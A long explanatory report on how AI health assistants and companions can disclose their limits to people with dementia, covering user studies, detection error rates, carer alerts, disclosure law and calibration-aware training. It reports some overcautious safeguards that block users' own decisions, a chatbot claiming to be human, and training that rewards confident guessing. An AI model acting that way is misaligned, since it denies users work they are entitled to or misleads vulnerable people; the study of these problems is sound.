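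A misheard word that she corrects on the spot doesn't need an alert. Her daughter would soon stop reading the alerts if she got one for every breakdown, at the rates in the home studies.

The device also has to correct the wrong answer everywhere else it appears. A line on the kitchen screen reading "Heart pill taken 8:05" would show the woman the same mistake every time she walked past, long after she had forgotten the spoken correction. The screen should read "Heart pill still in box. Wait for pharmacist." The daughter's app should show the same status but keep the noon answer in its history, marked as an error. If the woman says at three, "But you told me I'd taken it," the device can answer, "I got that wrong. Your pill is still in the box," and repeat the pharmacist's latest advice.

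## Fitting disclosure to the person and involving carers

The woman has to be willing to let her daughter know about her pills before the device alerts her daughter. Somebody also has to tell the device that the woman has dementia, or it will treat her like any other user. People with mild impairment often object to special treatment and to involving relatives, while people with severe impairment rarely object, perhaps because they no longer can.

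### Five kinds of safeguard and how people took them

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with diagnosed cognitive impairment used AI systems for health and companionship. Based on doctors' assessments or screening tests, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe, so the mild group may include people with mild dementia as well as MCI. The researchers interviewed 31 participants directly. Relatives or doctors spoke for the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment.

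The systems included medical question-answering assistants, health apps, memory training tools and companions. Meng and colleagues found five kinds of safeguard in them.

| Safeguard | What the system does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Capability constraint | Limits what it will answer and how certain it sounds | When a man asked about dizziness, it said there were many possible causes and told him to contact a doctor |
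| Human oversight | Brings in another person before the user acts | A man couldn't change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan |
| Cognitive engagement | Asks questions instead of giving the answer | When a man couldn't find his medicine, it asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before |
| Relationship regulation | Limits long chats and suggests other company | It broke off a conversation and told a man to do something else |
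| Risk transparency and control | Shows warnings and recording notices, and lets users or carers change settings | A son decided which settings his mother could have switched on |

Cognitive engagement helps people think for themselves, while the other four protect them mainly by restricting what they or the system can do. Nearly everyone with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described conflicts between protection and independence. The man with dizziness trusted the system more because it didn't diagnose him, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Another man complained that the system always told him to ask a doctor when he only wanted "a general idea".

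The safeguards also became a burden in combination. One woman said that tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people, and that "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers". A designer who tests each safeguard separately could miss this.

Some warnings worked without being understood. One woman saw a message telling her not to handle an issue herself and to contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. This would look like a success in a usage log, but a scammer could easily direct someone who stops at any official-looking message. A notice about recording made one man uneasy because he didn't know what it meant. Another man understood such a notice and became careful about what he said, which protects his privacy but could lead him to leave out a symptom when talking about his health.

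Among people with severe impairment, such complaints almost disappeared. "She just does whatever she's told," said one relative. Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that the safeguards suit these users. They may be less able to notice a restriction or object to it. They also use the systems less and ask less of them, and carers often work through the steps and check the advice before passing it on. Some acceptance is probably genuine. A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about getting so little information, but that it was now "just right for me". Nobody with severe impairment gave a first-hand account, so we can't tell how many would agree with him.

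Interviews like these can explain why people object to a safeguard, but not how often they do or whether the safeguard prevents harm. People with memory problems were recalling past events. The interviewers' list of prompts mentioned repeated questions, refusals and required confirmation, which may have encouraged people to bring them up. Doctors mostly saw the patients in clinics and relatives saw them at home, so their accounts aren't interchangeable. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they compared people at different stages and did not see anyone's objections fade.

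### How a system could learn that someone is impaired

Meng and colleagues want systems to adjust their safeguards to each user. To do that, a system has to find out whether a user is impaired, from the user, a carer, or the way the user talks or writes.

Asking users whether they have a cognitive impairment is the most respectful way to fit disclosure to them, but it fails with people who have anosognosia (unawareness of their own impairment) and with those not yet diagnosed. Thongbue Wongbandue was still waiting for his dementia screening when he began talking to the chatbot. A device could avoid part of the problem by asking about preferences instead, with questions such as "Would you like shorter answers?", which people can say yes to without thinking of themselves as impaired.

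A carer who sees the user every day may know more about them than a questionnaire could reveal. Yadav and colleagues already rely on carers to check the records behind their assistant, which doesn't handle diagnosis or treatment decisions. But carers tend to put safety first. In Meng and colleagues' interviews, carers and doctors emphasised controlling risk, while users with mild impairment emphasised their own judgment. A carer may also have memory problems. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten pairs of older adults and informal carers in the United States. All ten older adults and five of the carers reported cognitive decline.

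Software could also look for signs of impairment in speech or writing. Researchers are already exploring conversational AI as a screening tool, as in *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026). An AI companion could analyse everyday conversation without the user noticing, whereas people know when they are taking a screening test. Pauses and missing words can also come from tiredness, a stammer or speaking a second language. Even a correct result wouldn't show whether the user can make a particular decision.

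### Why most of the people flagged could be unimpaired

Suppose 10% of a product's users are impaired. A detector correctly flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 85% of the others alone (its specificity). These figures are illustrative. Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not impaired | 135 | 765 | 900 |
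| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really impaired is

(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.215 ≈ 37%

So 63% of the flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies most users correctly. Unimpaired users outnumber impaired ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the detector's high success rate among impaired users.

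The result depends heavily on who uses the product. In the Northern Irish survey, 22% of people aged 65 and over had dementia or MCI. At that prevalence, 60% of the people the same detector flagged would be impaired. In a memory clinic where 60% of patients were impaired, the figure would be 89%. A detector that works well in a clinic could therefore do badly in a general chatbot.

Requiring two flags would help if the detector's errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because someone whose stammer triggers a false flag today will still have the stammer tomorrow. With independent errors, the detector would flag 64 of the 100 impaired users and about 20 unimpaired users, so 76% of its flags would be right, though it would miss 36 impaired users instead of 20.

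How much a false flag matters depends on what the system does next. If it only shortens its sentences, the 135 unimpaired people lose little. If it requires a relative's approval, they get the treatment that the man with dizziness resented, though they have no impairment. If it tells relatives that these people may have dementia, it spreads a false health claim about all 135. The 20 impaired people it missed get no extra protection.

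### What a simple version can leave out

Giving everyone the simple version would avoid the need for detection. Nobody would have to admit to a diagnosis, and the 20 people the detector missed would benefit too. Most unimpaired users can cope with short sentences, but a simpler answer may also contain less information.

*PlainMedScale* (2026), which compares medical texts at several levels of difficulty, describes omission as intrinsic to simplification and says that its adequacy depends on the text's purpose. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) warns that simplification can drop or distort clinically important qualifiers. In health advice, a qualifier is often the disclosure itself. Shortening "You can wait until tomorrow unless you feel faint" to "You can wait until tomorrow" removes a warning that could save someone's life.

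Models may leave out content even when nobody has asked for a simpler answer. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions and varied the wording to produce 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Some prompts used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language, as a person with low health literacy might. The five models answered practically every question, with almost no disclaimers, and reviewers with medical training found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

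But the less technical questions got slightly less useful answers. These answers lost more important content, by 0.117 points on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is worse. They were also less complete (by 0.099 points) and gave fewer concrete next steps (by 0.078). These differences are modest, though all five models lost more content on the less technical questions. The choice of model mattered more, with average scores for lost content ranging from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3.

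Xu and colleagues also tested questions that began with phrases such as "I know you are not a doctor, but". In English, these got less informative answers than the same questions without the phrase. The effect was very small, but it suggests that users don't get better information by showing they have understood a disclaimer.

Telling the models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the language reduced the loss by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus. It slightly increased the loss for DeepSeek, so developers need to test such an instruction on each model. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and used another language model for most of the scoring. No patients took part, so the results don't show how models respond to people with dementia or whether the missing content would have changed anyone's decision.

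Developers should also be cautious about adapting answers to the user, because they can't assume that a model will do it well. MIT News, in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, reports that leading models did worse for people with less formal education or weaker English. The study was not about cognitive impairment, and newer models may differ from those tested, which included GPT-4 according to the MIT Media Lab's account. However, *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which plain-language summaries written by models were sometimes as readable and informative as those written by people.

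A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a short first answer and offer the detail on request. A clinician would decide which facts the short answer must always contain. For the heart pill, these might be that the woman shouldn't take another one yet and should get help if she feels faint. How the drug works can wait until she asks. The first answer has to be safe on its own, because someone who forgets there is more to hear won't ask for it.

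### Helping people decide for themselves

A short answer still leaves open who makes the decision. Tanis and Lewis, whom Meng and colleagues cite, apply to AI the principle of dignity of risk, which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks without others shielding them from every harm. A man who wants his reminder an hour later may be wrong, as anyone might, but that alone is a poor reason to lock the setting.

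Dignity of risk is also an argument for disclosure, since people can only choose to take a risk they know about. The principle has limits for the same reason. A woman who takes a second heart pill because she has forgotten the first hasn't chosen to risk a double dose.

Supported decision-making puts this idea into practice. A supporter helps a person understand, make and carry out a decision, but does not make it for her. It is also a legal principle, but many families do something similar without using the term. *The Only Thing Certain About This is Uncertainty* (Benandi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with ten carers and six people with MCI. Carers often arranged a task so that the person could still do it, even when it would have been quicker to do it themselves.

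One man with mild cognitive impairment didn't like telling Alexa what to put on the shopping list, so he now says what they need and his wife or partner tells the device. Another carer planned to leave her husband notes about individual bills and check afterwards that he had paid them. A third relied on a smartwatch to stay in touch with a parent who liked to walk alone but had got lost in the neighbourhood.

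These arrangements let the person keep doing the task while someone else covers the part that has become difficult. The face scan instead stopped the man from changing his reminder at all. A better device could tell him, "Ten o'clock is later than your pharmacist advised. Do you still want to change it?" If he says yes, it would make the change, unless the pharmacist has marked the timing as critical.

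The families in this study all came from one clinical programme that taught strategies for living with MCI, so they may be unusually good at this. Benandi and colleagues also had no first-hand account from four of the people with MCI, partly because some carers thought an interview would be too tiring for them. Those carers may have been kind and correct, but they were also deciding whether another person got to speak.

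### What an alert gives away

A carer alert can support a user, but it also reveals something about them. The older adults whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, all on low incomes or from poorer neighbourhoods, gave particular tasks to particular people and hid from their families how much help they received. In five of the ten pairs, the carer was a friend or neighbour. A device that sent every alert to an adult child by default could contact the wrong person and expose an arrangement that the user had deliberately kept private.

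Even an accurate message can tell a carer more than the user wants them to know. Suppose a kitchen device tells a woman's daughter that a neighbour opened the pill box to refill it. The daughter learns that her mother no longer fills it herself, which her mother may have wanted to keep private. The message "Please ring your mother about her heart pill" would bring help without revealing this.

Lee and colleagues also discuss whom a device appears to work for. They cite earlier research in which older adults expected an AI agent to support their independence at first, then gradually align with a carer as they declined. If the device makes this change without telling the user, she may keep confiding in it as though it still worked only for her. Because she may forget a single announcement, the device should tell her each time it shares something with her carer, for example by saying, "I'm letting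 Anna know about your pill."

Relatives can also misuse what they learn from regular alerts, which can show when a woman goes out, who visits her and what worries her. A controlling son could use them to question her about every trip, and an abusive one could find out that she had asked a chatbot for help. If he also manages the account, she can't switch the alerts off. The interview studies described here don't measure how often this happens. *Online safety challenges in dementia and mild cognitive impairment* (Talbot, Lovett and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 public resources on online safety offered limited guidance on sharing login details, so families get little help in preventing this misuse.

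Carers also want control over information about themselves. *CareMirror* (2026), a study of technology for the wellbeing of dementia carers, recommends letting carers decide what the system shares about them, with whom and when. One carer worried that an AI note-taker could mishear something and put the wrong diagnosis in a patient's records. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to the person with dementia, who may find it harder to notice and correct a false report about herself.

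Alerts also make work for carers who may already have too much. One carer in the study by Benandi and colleagues said she had to be "the secretary", passing family photographs on to her husband. Another was about to have eye surgery and had asked a sister to stay with the man with MCI, but the sister couldn't pick him up if he fell. A list of backup contacts should therefore include what each person can do.

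While she still can, the user should choose who gets alerts, and choosing a friend or a nurse should be as easy as choosing a relative. Each alert should contain only what the recipient needs in order to help. Someone who doesn't receive the alerts, such as a nurse or social worker, should be able to review the arrangement and stop it.

### A proposal for grading disclosure

The table proposes how a device could combine these ideas. It is a starting point for testing, and nobody has tried it with users.

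| Stakes | No known impairment, or mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as the year of a film | Gives a short answer and mentions any real doubt | Same, with fewer details | Answers simply and doesn't press a correction |
| Medium, such as moving a reminder | Explains the consequence and lets the user decide | Offers two clear choices and suggests asking a supporter | A carer decides after finding out what the user wants |
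| High, such as a possible double dose | Gives one safe instruction and rings the person the user chose in advance | Also alerts the chosen carer and keeps the alert open until someone has helped | Alerts the responsible carer or nurse at once and doesn't rely on the user to act |

Every user starts in the left-hand column. The man with dizziness would keep making his own everyday decisions, and no relative would have to approve a new reminder time. Low-stakes answers would not include an automatic referral, which should also reduce the build-up of steps that the woman with mild impairment complained about.

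The system should not move anyone to another column because of how they speak. If a detector flags someone, the system could ask, "Would you like shorter answers?" The 135 unimpaired people flagged by mistake would answer one unnecessary question, and no relative would hear about it. The 20 impaired people the detector missed would still get the safe instruction about a double dose.

Some of those 20 would forget the instruction, which is a drawback of starting everyone on the left. The device can reduce this risk by responding to behaviour relevant to the decision at hand. If a user asks about the same pill three times in an hour, for whatever reason, the device can keep the answer on its screen and offer to ring someone. This could annoy a user who is only being careful, but she can decline the offer.

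The columns also don't capture how ability varies between decisions and over time. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to choose a reminder time, and someone with mild dementia may be unable to judge a large bank transfer. A setting chosen during delirium may be wrong a week later. A carer or clinician should therefore be able to change the setting for one kind of decision without changing the rest, and each extra restriction should expire unless somebody renews it.

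In the right-hand column, a lack of complaints isn't evidence that the setting is right. Staff or relatives would have to watch for signs of refusal, as in process consent, and someone other than the main carer should check from time to time whether the person could manage with fewer restrictions.

The hardest case is a user who refuses a stricter setting that her son says she needs. He may be right, or he may want control over her. The device can't determine which, so it should keep the existing setting until a clinician with no stake in the dispute has assessed her ability to make that decision. If the son is right, she will be less protected while they wait for the assessment.

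## What the law requires

Capacity law, which applies to decisions of every kind, governs disputes over a stricter setting. The laws written specifically for AI are narrower and mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. None of the notices in the table would disclose that the kitchen device can't detect whether the woman took her pill, and no company has to check that an adult understood the notice. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

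| Law | What people must be told | When | Who is owed it | Is understanding required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | They are not communicating with a human | At the start, and every three hours if the conversation continues | Every user of an AI companion | No |
| California, SB 243 | The chatbot is not human | No fixed time for adults | Users of a companion chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person | No |
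| California, AB 3030 | AI generated the message, and how to reach a person | Depends on the medium | Patients of clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | No, though the instructions must be clear |
| California, Adam's Law (main duties from July 2027) | They are dealing with AI | Periodically in long sessions | Users under 18 | Notices must suit children |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | They are dealing with AI | By the first interaction | Everyone, unless it is obvious | Notices must be clear and accessible |

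### Notices in New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies whether or not anyone would mistake the companion for a human. Under the wording in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the opening notice "need not exceed once per day", which is a weakness for people with memory loss. A woman who hears the notice at breakfast may not hear it again when she starts a new conversation after lunch, even if she has forgotten it. The company can also choose between speech and writing, so it could put a talking companion's notice on a small screen.

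Supporters of the three-hour reminder had in mind people who know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human, a problem described by the state legislator Alex Bores, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). A reminder interrupts their growing attachment, but it may do much less for someone who never understood what AI was. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but the law gives users no right to sue.

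California considered a similar rule and narrowed it. An earlier version of SB 243, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours. The final law kept the three-hour reminders only for users the company knows to be minors. Adults get a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human.

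Some home devices fall outside SB 243. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists an exemption for stand-alone consumer devices that don't sustain relationships or elicit emotional responses. A device that only answers questions about pills would probably qualify, but ElliQ probably wouldn't, because it is meant to keep its owner company.

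The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, has the most useful rules on where to place an AI disclaimer. The disclaimer must come at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at both the start and the end of a phone call. Someone who loses track halfway through a chat can therefore still see the disclaimer. Patients must also get clear instructions for reaching a human.

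However, the duty falls on healthcare providers, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that someone consults directly at home. It also excludes administrative messages, such as those about appointments, and any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The disclaimer only identifies the message as AI-generated, so a patient could understand it and still not know that a dose given in the message might be wrong.

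### Europe's duty to inform

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act but kept that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions a four-month grace period for some existing systems, which would have ended on 2 December.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains that people must receive this information clearly by their first interaction, in a form that meets accessibility rules. Under the guidelines, providers should also inform people "effectively and consistently" for as long as the system is in use. That could support an argument for repeating the notice to someone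 who forgets it, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The reasonable person

The test in California's SB 243 depends on what a reasonable person would think, and the test in Europe's Article 50 on what someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would. Under Article 50, the provider doesn't have to disclose the use of AI if it would be obvious to that person. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, Utah and Maine have disclosure requirements similar to California's.

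Such a standard makes sense because companies can't foresee every misunderstanding, and some people will misread even a very clear notice. But dementia can take away the qualities that the European test assumes. A company could argue that it owes no further notice because a small "AI" label would keep any reasonable person from being misled. That argument is weaker if the chatbot insists that it is real, as Thongbue Wongbandue's did.

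The European test varies somewhat with the audience. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* describes the standard in the draft guidelines as the average member of the target audience. According to Covington, another law firm, the assessment also considers whether that audience may include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The compliance company TrustArc reports that the final text calls for special consideration of people made vulnerable by age or disability. The provider of a companion sold for dementia care would therefore struggle to rely on the exception. It is less clear what the provider of a general chatbot owes the small share of its users who have dementia.

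Under the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their choices. Misleading a significant minority of them is enough. If a company aims the practice at a particular group, such as elderly or terminally ill people, the FTC considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group.

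The choice of group can change the result. Suppose a companion has 1,000 users, 100 of whom have dementia, and its notice fails to inform 60 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900. The notice fails for 7.8% of all users but 60% of users with dementia. The FTC doesn't apply a fixed percentage, but a company would find the 60% figure much harder to defend.

The FTC's policy also covers omissions, so it can apply to limits not mentioned in the AI notices. A company could be deceiving families if it advertised the kitchen device as a way to know that a parent had taken her medicine without mentioning that the sensor detects only the lid, even if everyone knew the device was a machine.

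The main weakness is that the practice must be aimed at the group. A general chatbot isn't aimed at people with dementia, although some of them use it. EU consumer law handles this better. Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice may be judged from the perspective of the average member of a group that is vulnerable because of age or mental infirmity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that it would distort that group's behaviour in particular.

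### What California requires for children

California has gone much further for people under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires disclosures to children to be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By 2028, companies must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

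Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest or discouraging the child from sharing a health concern with a suitable adult. Cognitively vulnerable adults are not entitled to equivalent limits on what a chatbot says during a conversation. Some adults may benefit incidentally, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections.

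Extending the whole law to adults with dementia would be a mistake. By default, it limits children to two hours of chatting a day and lets only a parent change the limit. An adult's son or daughter doesn't automatically have a parent's authority, and many people with mild impairment already resent having to ask relatives for permission. The law's requirements on wording and testing would be much easier to apply to these adults.

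Under the law's text, a company facing an imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them choose the crisis line instead.

Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's requirement that minors get reminders every three hours. The repeal has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. During those six months, California law might not require periodic reminders for anyone.

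### Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not deal with notices. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion, and it has been in force since 2 February 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Omnibus added new prohibited practices to the Act.

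An AI companion that used a man's memory loss to sell him the same subscription repeatedly could well break this ban if he lost a significant amount of money. A kitchen device that wrongly told a woman she had taken her pill might cause worse harm without exploiting anything. Most of the failures that better disclosure could prevent are ordinary mistakes like this one, so the ban is a poor substitute for a duty to disclose limits.

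### The legal test of capacity

Capacity law comes closest to identifying what this group needs, because it starts with the person and the decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. These criteria resemble the psychologists' four abilities, except that the Act includes retention and has no separate test of appreciation.

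The Act also says that nobody may treat a person as unable to understand a matter unless they have explained it in a way that suits her, such as in simple language or with pictures. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide. The relevant information includes the likely consequences of each choice. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

Retaining the information for only a short time doesn't rule out capacity either. Suppose the woman's daughter asks her, "May the device alert me if you miss a pill?" If the woman can keep the main facts in mind long enough to weigh them and answer, her decision can be valid even if she has forgotten the conversation by lunchtime.

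A user who remembers information only long enough to make a decision can still give valid consent, but by the afternoon she may not know that the device sends her daughter alerts. A designer who relied only on the legal test could therefore obtain valid consent and still make a device that is unsafe for her.

The Act governs how people make decisions with or for someone who may lack capacity. It doesn't impose a general duty on chatbot companies to explain their products, so in practice explaining them is left to the relative, care worker or clinician who introduces the device.

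### The dispute over deciding for someone else

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows others to decide for a person who lacks capacity, in her best interests and taking her wishes and feelings into account. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities casts doubt on this approach because it recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it.

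The UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 strictly in its first general comment in 2014. In its view, poor decision-making ability never justifies removing a person's legal capacity, and states should help people make their own decisions instead of letting others decide for them. If nobody can establish what a person wants, even after real effort, supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own idea of her best interests.

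Critics, including some psychiatrists and lawyers, reply that this could leave people unprotected when they are delirious or severely ill. A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to say anything about a device's alerts, and whoever interprets her wishes will have considerable power, whatever the law calls that role. The committee's reading is influential but doesn't bind national courts. The UK has ratified the convention and still allows best-interests decisions, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

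Some limits on controlling another person's device settings apply under either approach. Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and measures that are proportionate, as short as possible and regularly reviewed. A son who controls his mother's device indefinitely, with nobody checking, would have trouble meeting those conditions even if substitute decisions are sometimes acceptable. The harder question is whose choice prevails when she objects to an alert that could save her life, and the two approaches can answer it differently.

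### Medical devices

Rules on medical devices come closer to requiring that users understand. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the medical and physical conditions of the intended users and to write instructions that those users can readily understand. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on human factors recommends testing a device with people who represent its intended users, partly to see whether they can carry out critical tasks.

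These rules apply only if the product legally counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. A companion that chats about health and reminds its owner to drink water may not be covered. The AI Act's additional duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products won't apply until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

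### Questions from the US Senate

American politicians have begun to ask about cognitive impairment directly. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, sent in February 2026, Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to consider extending its inquiry into AI companions, which focuses on children and teenagers, to older adults and people with disabilities. On 29 July, Gillibrand and Kelly wrote to the heads of nine companies, according to *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Senator Kelly's office.

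In the copy sent to OpenAI, members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging ask how the company accounts for the possibility that some users have cognitive impairment or difficulty understanding what AI can and can't do, and how it checks that older and disabled users understand. They also ask about alerts to carers and their effect on privacy, when a conversation reaches a human reviewer, and whether the company tracks deaths, hospitalisations and financial losses among users.

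The tracking question may be the most revealing, because a company that doesn't record such harms by age can't tell whether its warnings work worse for older users. Even age would be only a rough proxy for impairment. The senators asked for answers by 31 August 2026, but by early December no company appeared to have published its answers.

Two related bills are before the Senate. Senator Kelly and two Republican colleagues introduced the *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 24 June to address the effects of AI on older adults. The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, which Kelly and Senator Jim Justice introduced on 23 July, is more specific. *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, from Kelly's office, lists among the bill's provisions steps against designs that discourage users from seeking help from family or professionals, and a requirement to make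 clear that a chatbot is no substitute for professional advice. The bill would also have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance for companies on chatbots that interact with older adults.

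## Training models to disclose their limits

A company can satisfy most of these laws by giving the same notice in every conversation. A chatbot's training mostly determines whether it says "I can't tell whether you took the pill", and ordinary training tends to discourage such answers.

### Why training rewards guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, or reward, may come from an answer key or from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

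Tests with an answer key typically give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam in which students do best by never leaving a blank. Nine of the ten popular model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts. A developer who wants good results on these tests therefore has a reason to train the model to guess.

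Human preferences can make the problem worse. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) cites research showing that the models used to predict preferences rate answers higher when they express high confidence. Someone comparing two replies about the heart pill might also prefer "Yes, you took it at 8:05" to a reply that admits doubt, because they can't see the pill on the table.

### Penalising wrong answers

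Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

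In the kitchen example, the woman has swallowed her pill on 89% of the mornings when the box opens. With a threshold of 0.75, "Yes, you took it" scores 0.89 − 0.11 × 3 = 0.56 points on average, so a model trained this way should say yes. With a threshold of 0.9, the same answer scores 0.89 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10, so the model should say that it can't tell. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on who set the threshold and for which users. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm to a particular group of users, but consider this impractical for general tests. It is more practical for a company that makes a device for people with dementia. Because its users are less able to catch a mistake, the company could set a high threshold for questions about medicines.

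The rule is still crude because it deducts 9 points for any error, whether the result is a missed pill or a double dose. It also gives all abstentions the same score, so a bare "I don't know" scores the same as one that also gives the time the box opened and tells her what to do.

Training a model to follow a stated threshold also proved difficult. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with randomly chosen thresholds. Their model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, and changing the threshold made little difference.

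*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. The method divides the differences in score by their spread. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division makes a 9-point penalty equivalent to a 1-point penalty. The researchers removed the division and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

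That is real progress, but 81% is well below the 90% they asked for. On one set of short factual questions, accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points. A designer can't assume that a model will be right 90% of the time just because it was told to be.

A much simpler change, giving models an explicit option to abstain, also helps on medical questions. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that this consistently led to safer abstention, while larger models and more advanced prompts made little difference.

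### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can always answer and state how confident it is, instead of deciding whether to answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtract a Brier term, the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence. At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.6² = −0.36.

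If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The squared gap is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. The reward for doing so, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60% and only 0.20 if it says 100%. Wu and colleagues showed that averaging a rescaled version of the threshold rule over all thresholds produces the same reward.

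The Brier term only lightly penalizes overconfidence near certainty. If the model outputs 100% when the true figure is 89%, it loses only 0.11², or about 0.012 points, although the woman would get a wrong "yes" one time in nine. The logarithmic score that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used penalizes false certainty much more. It gives ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 100%.

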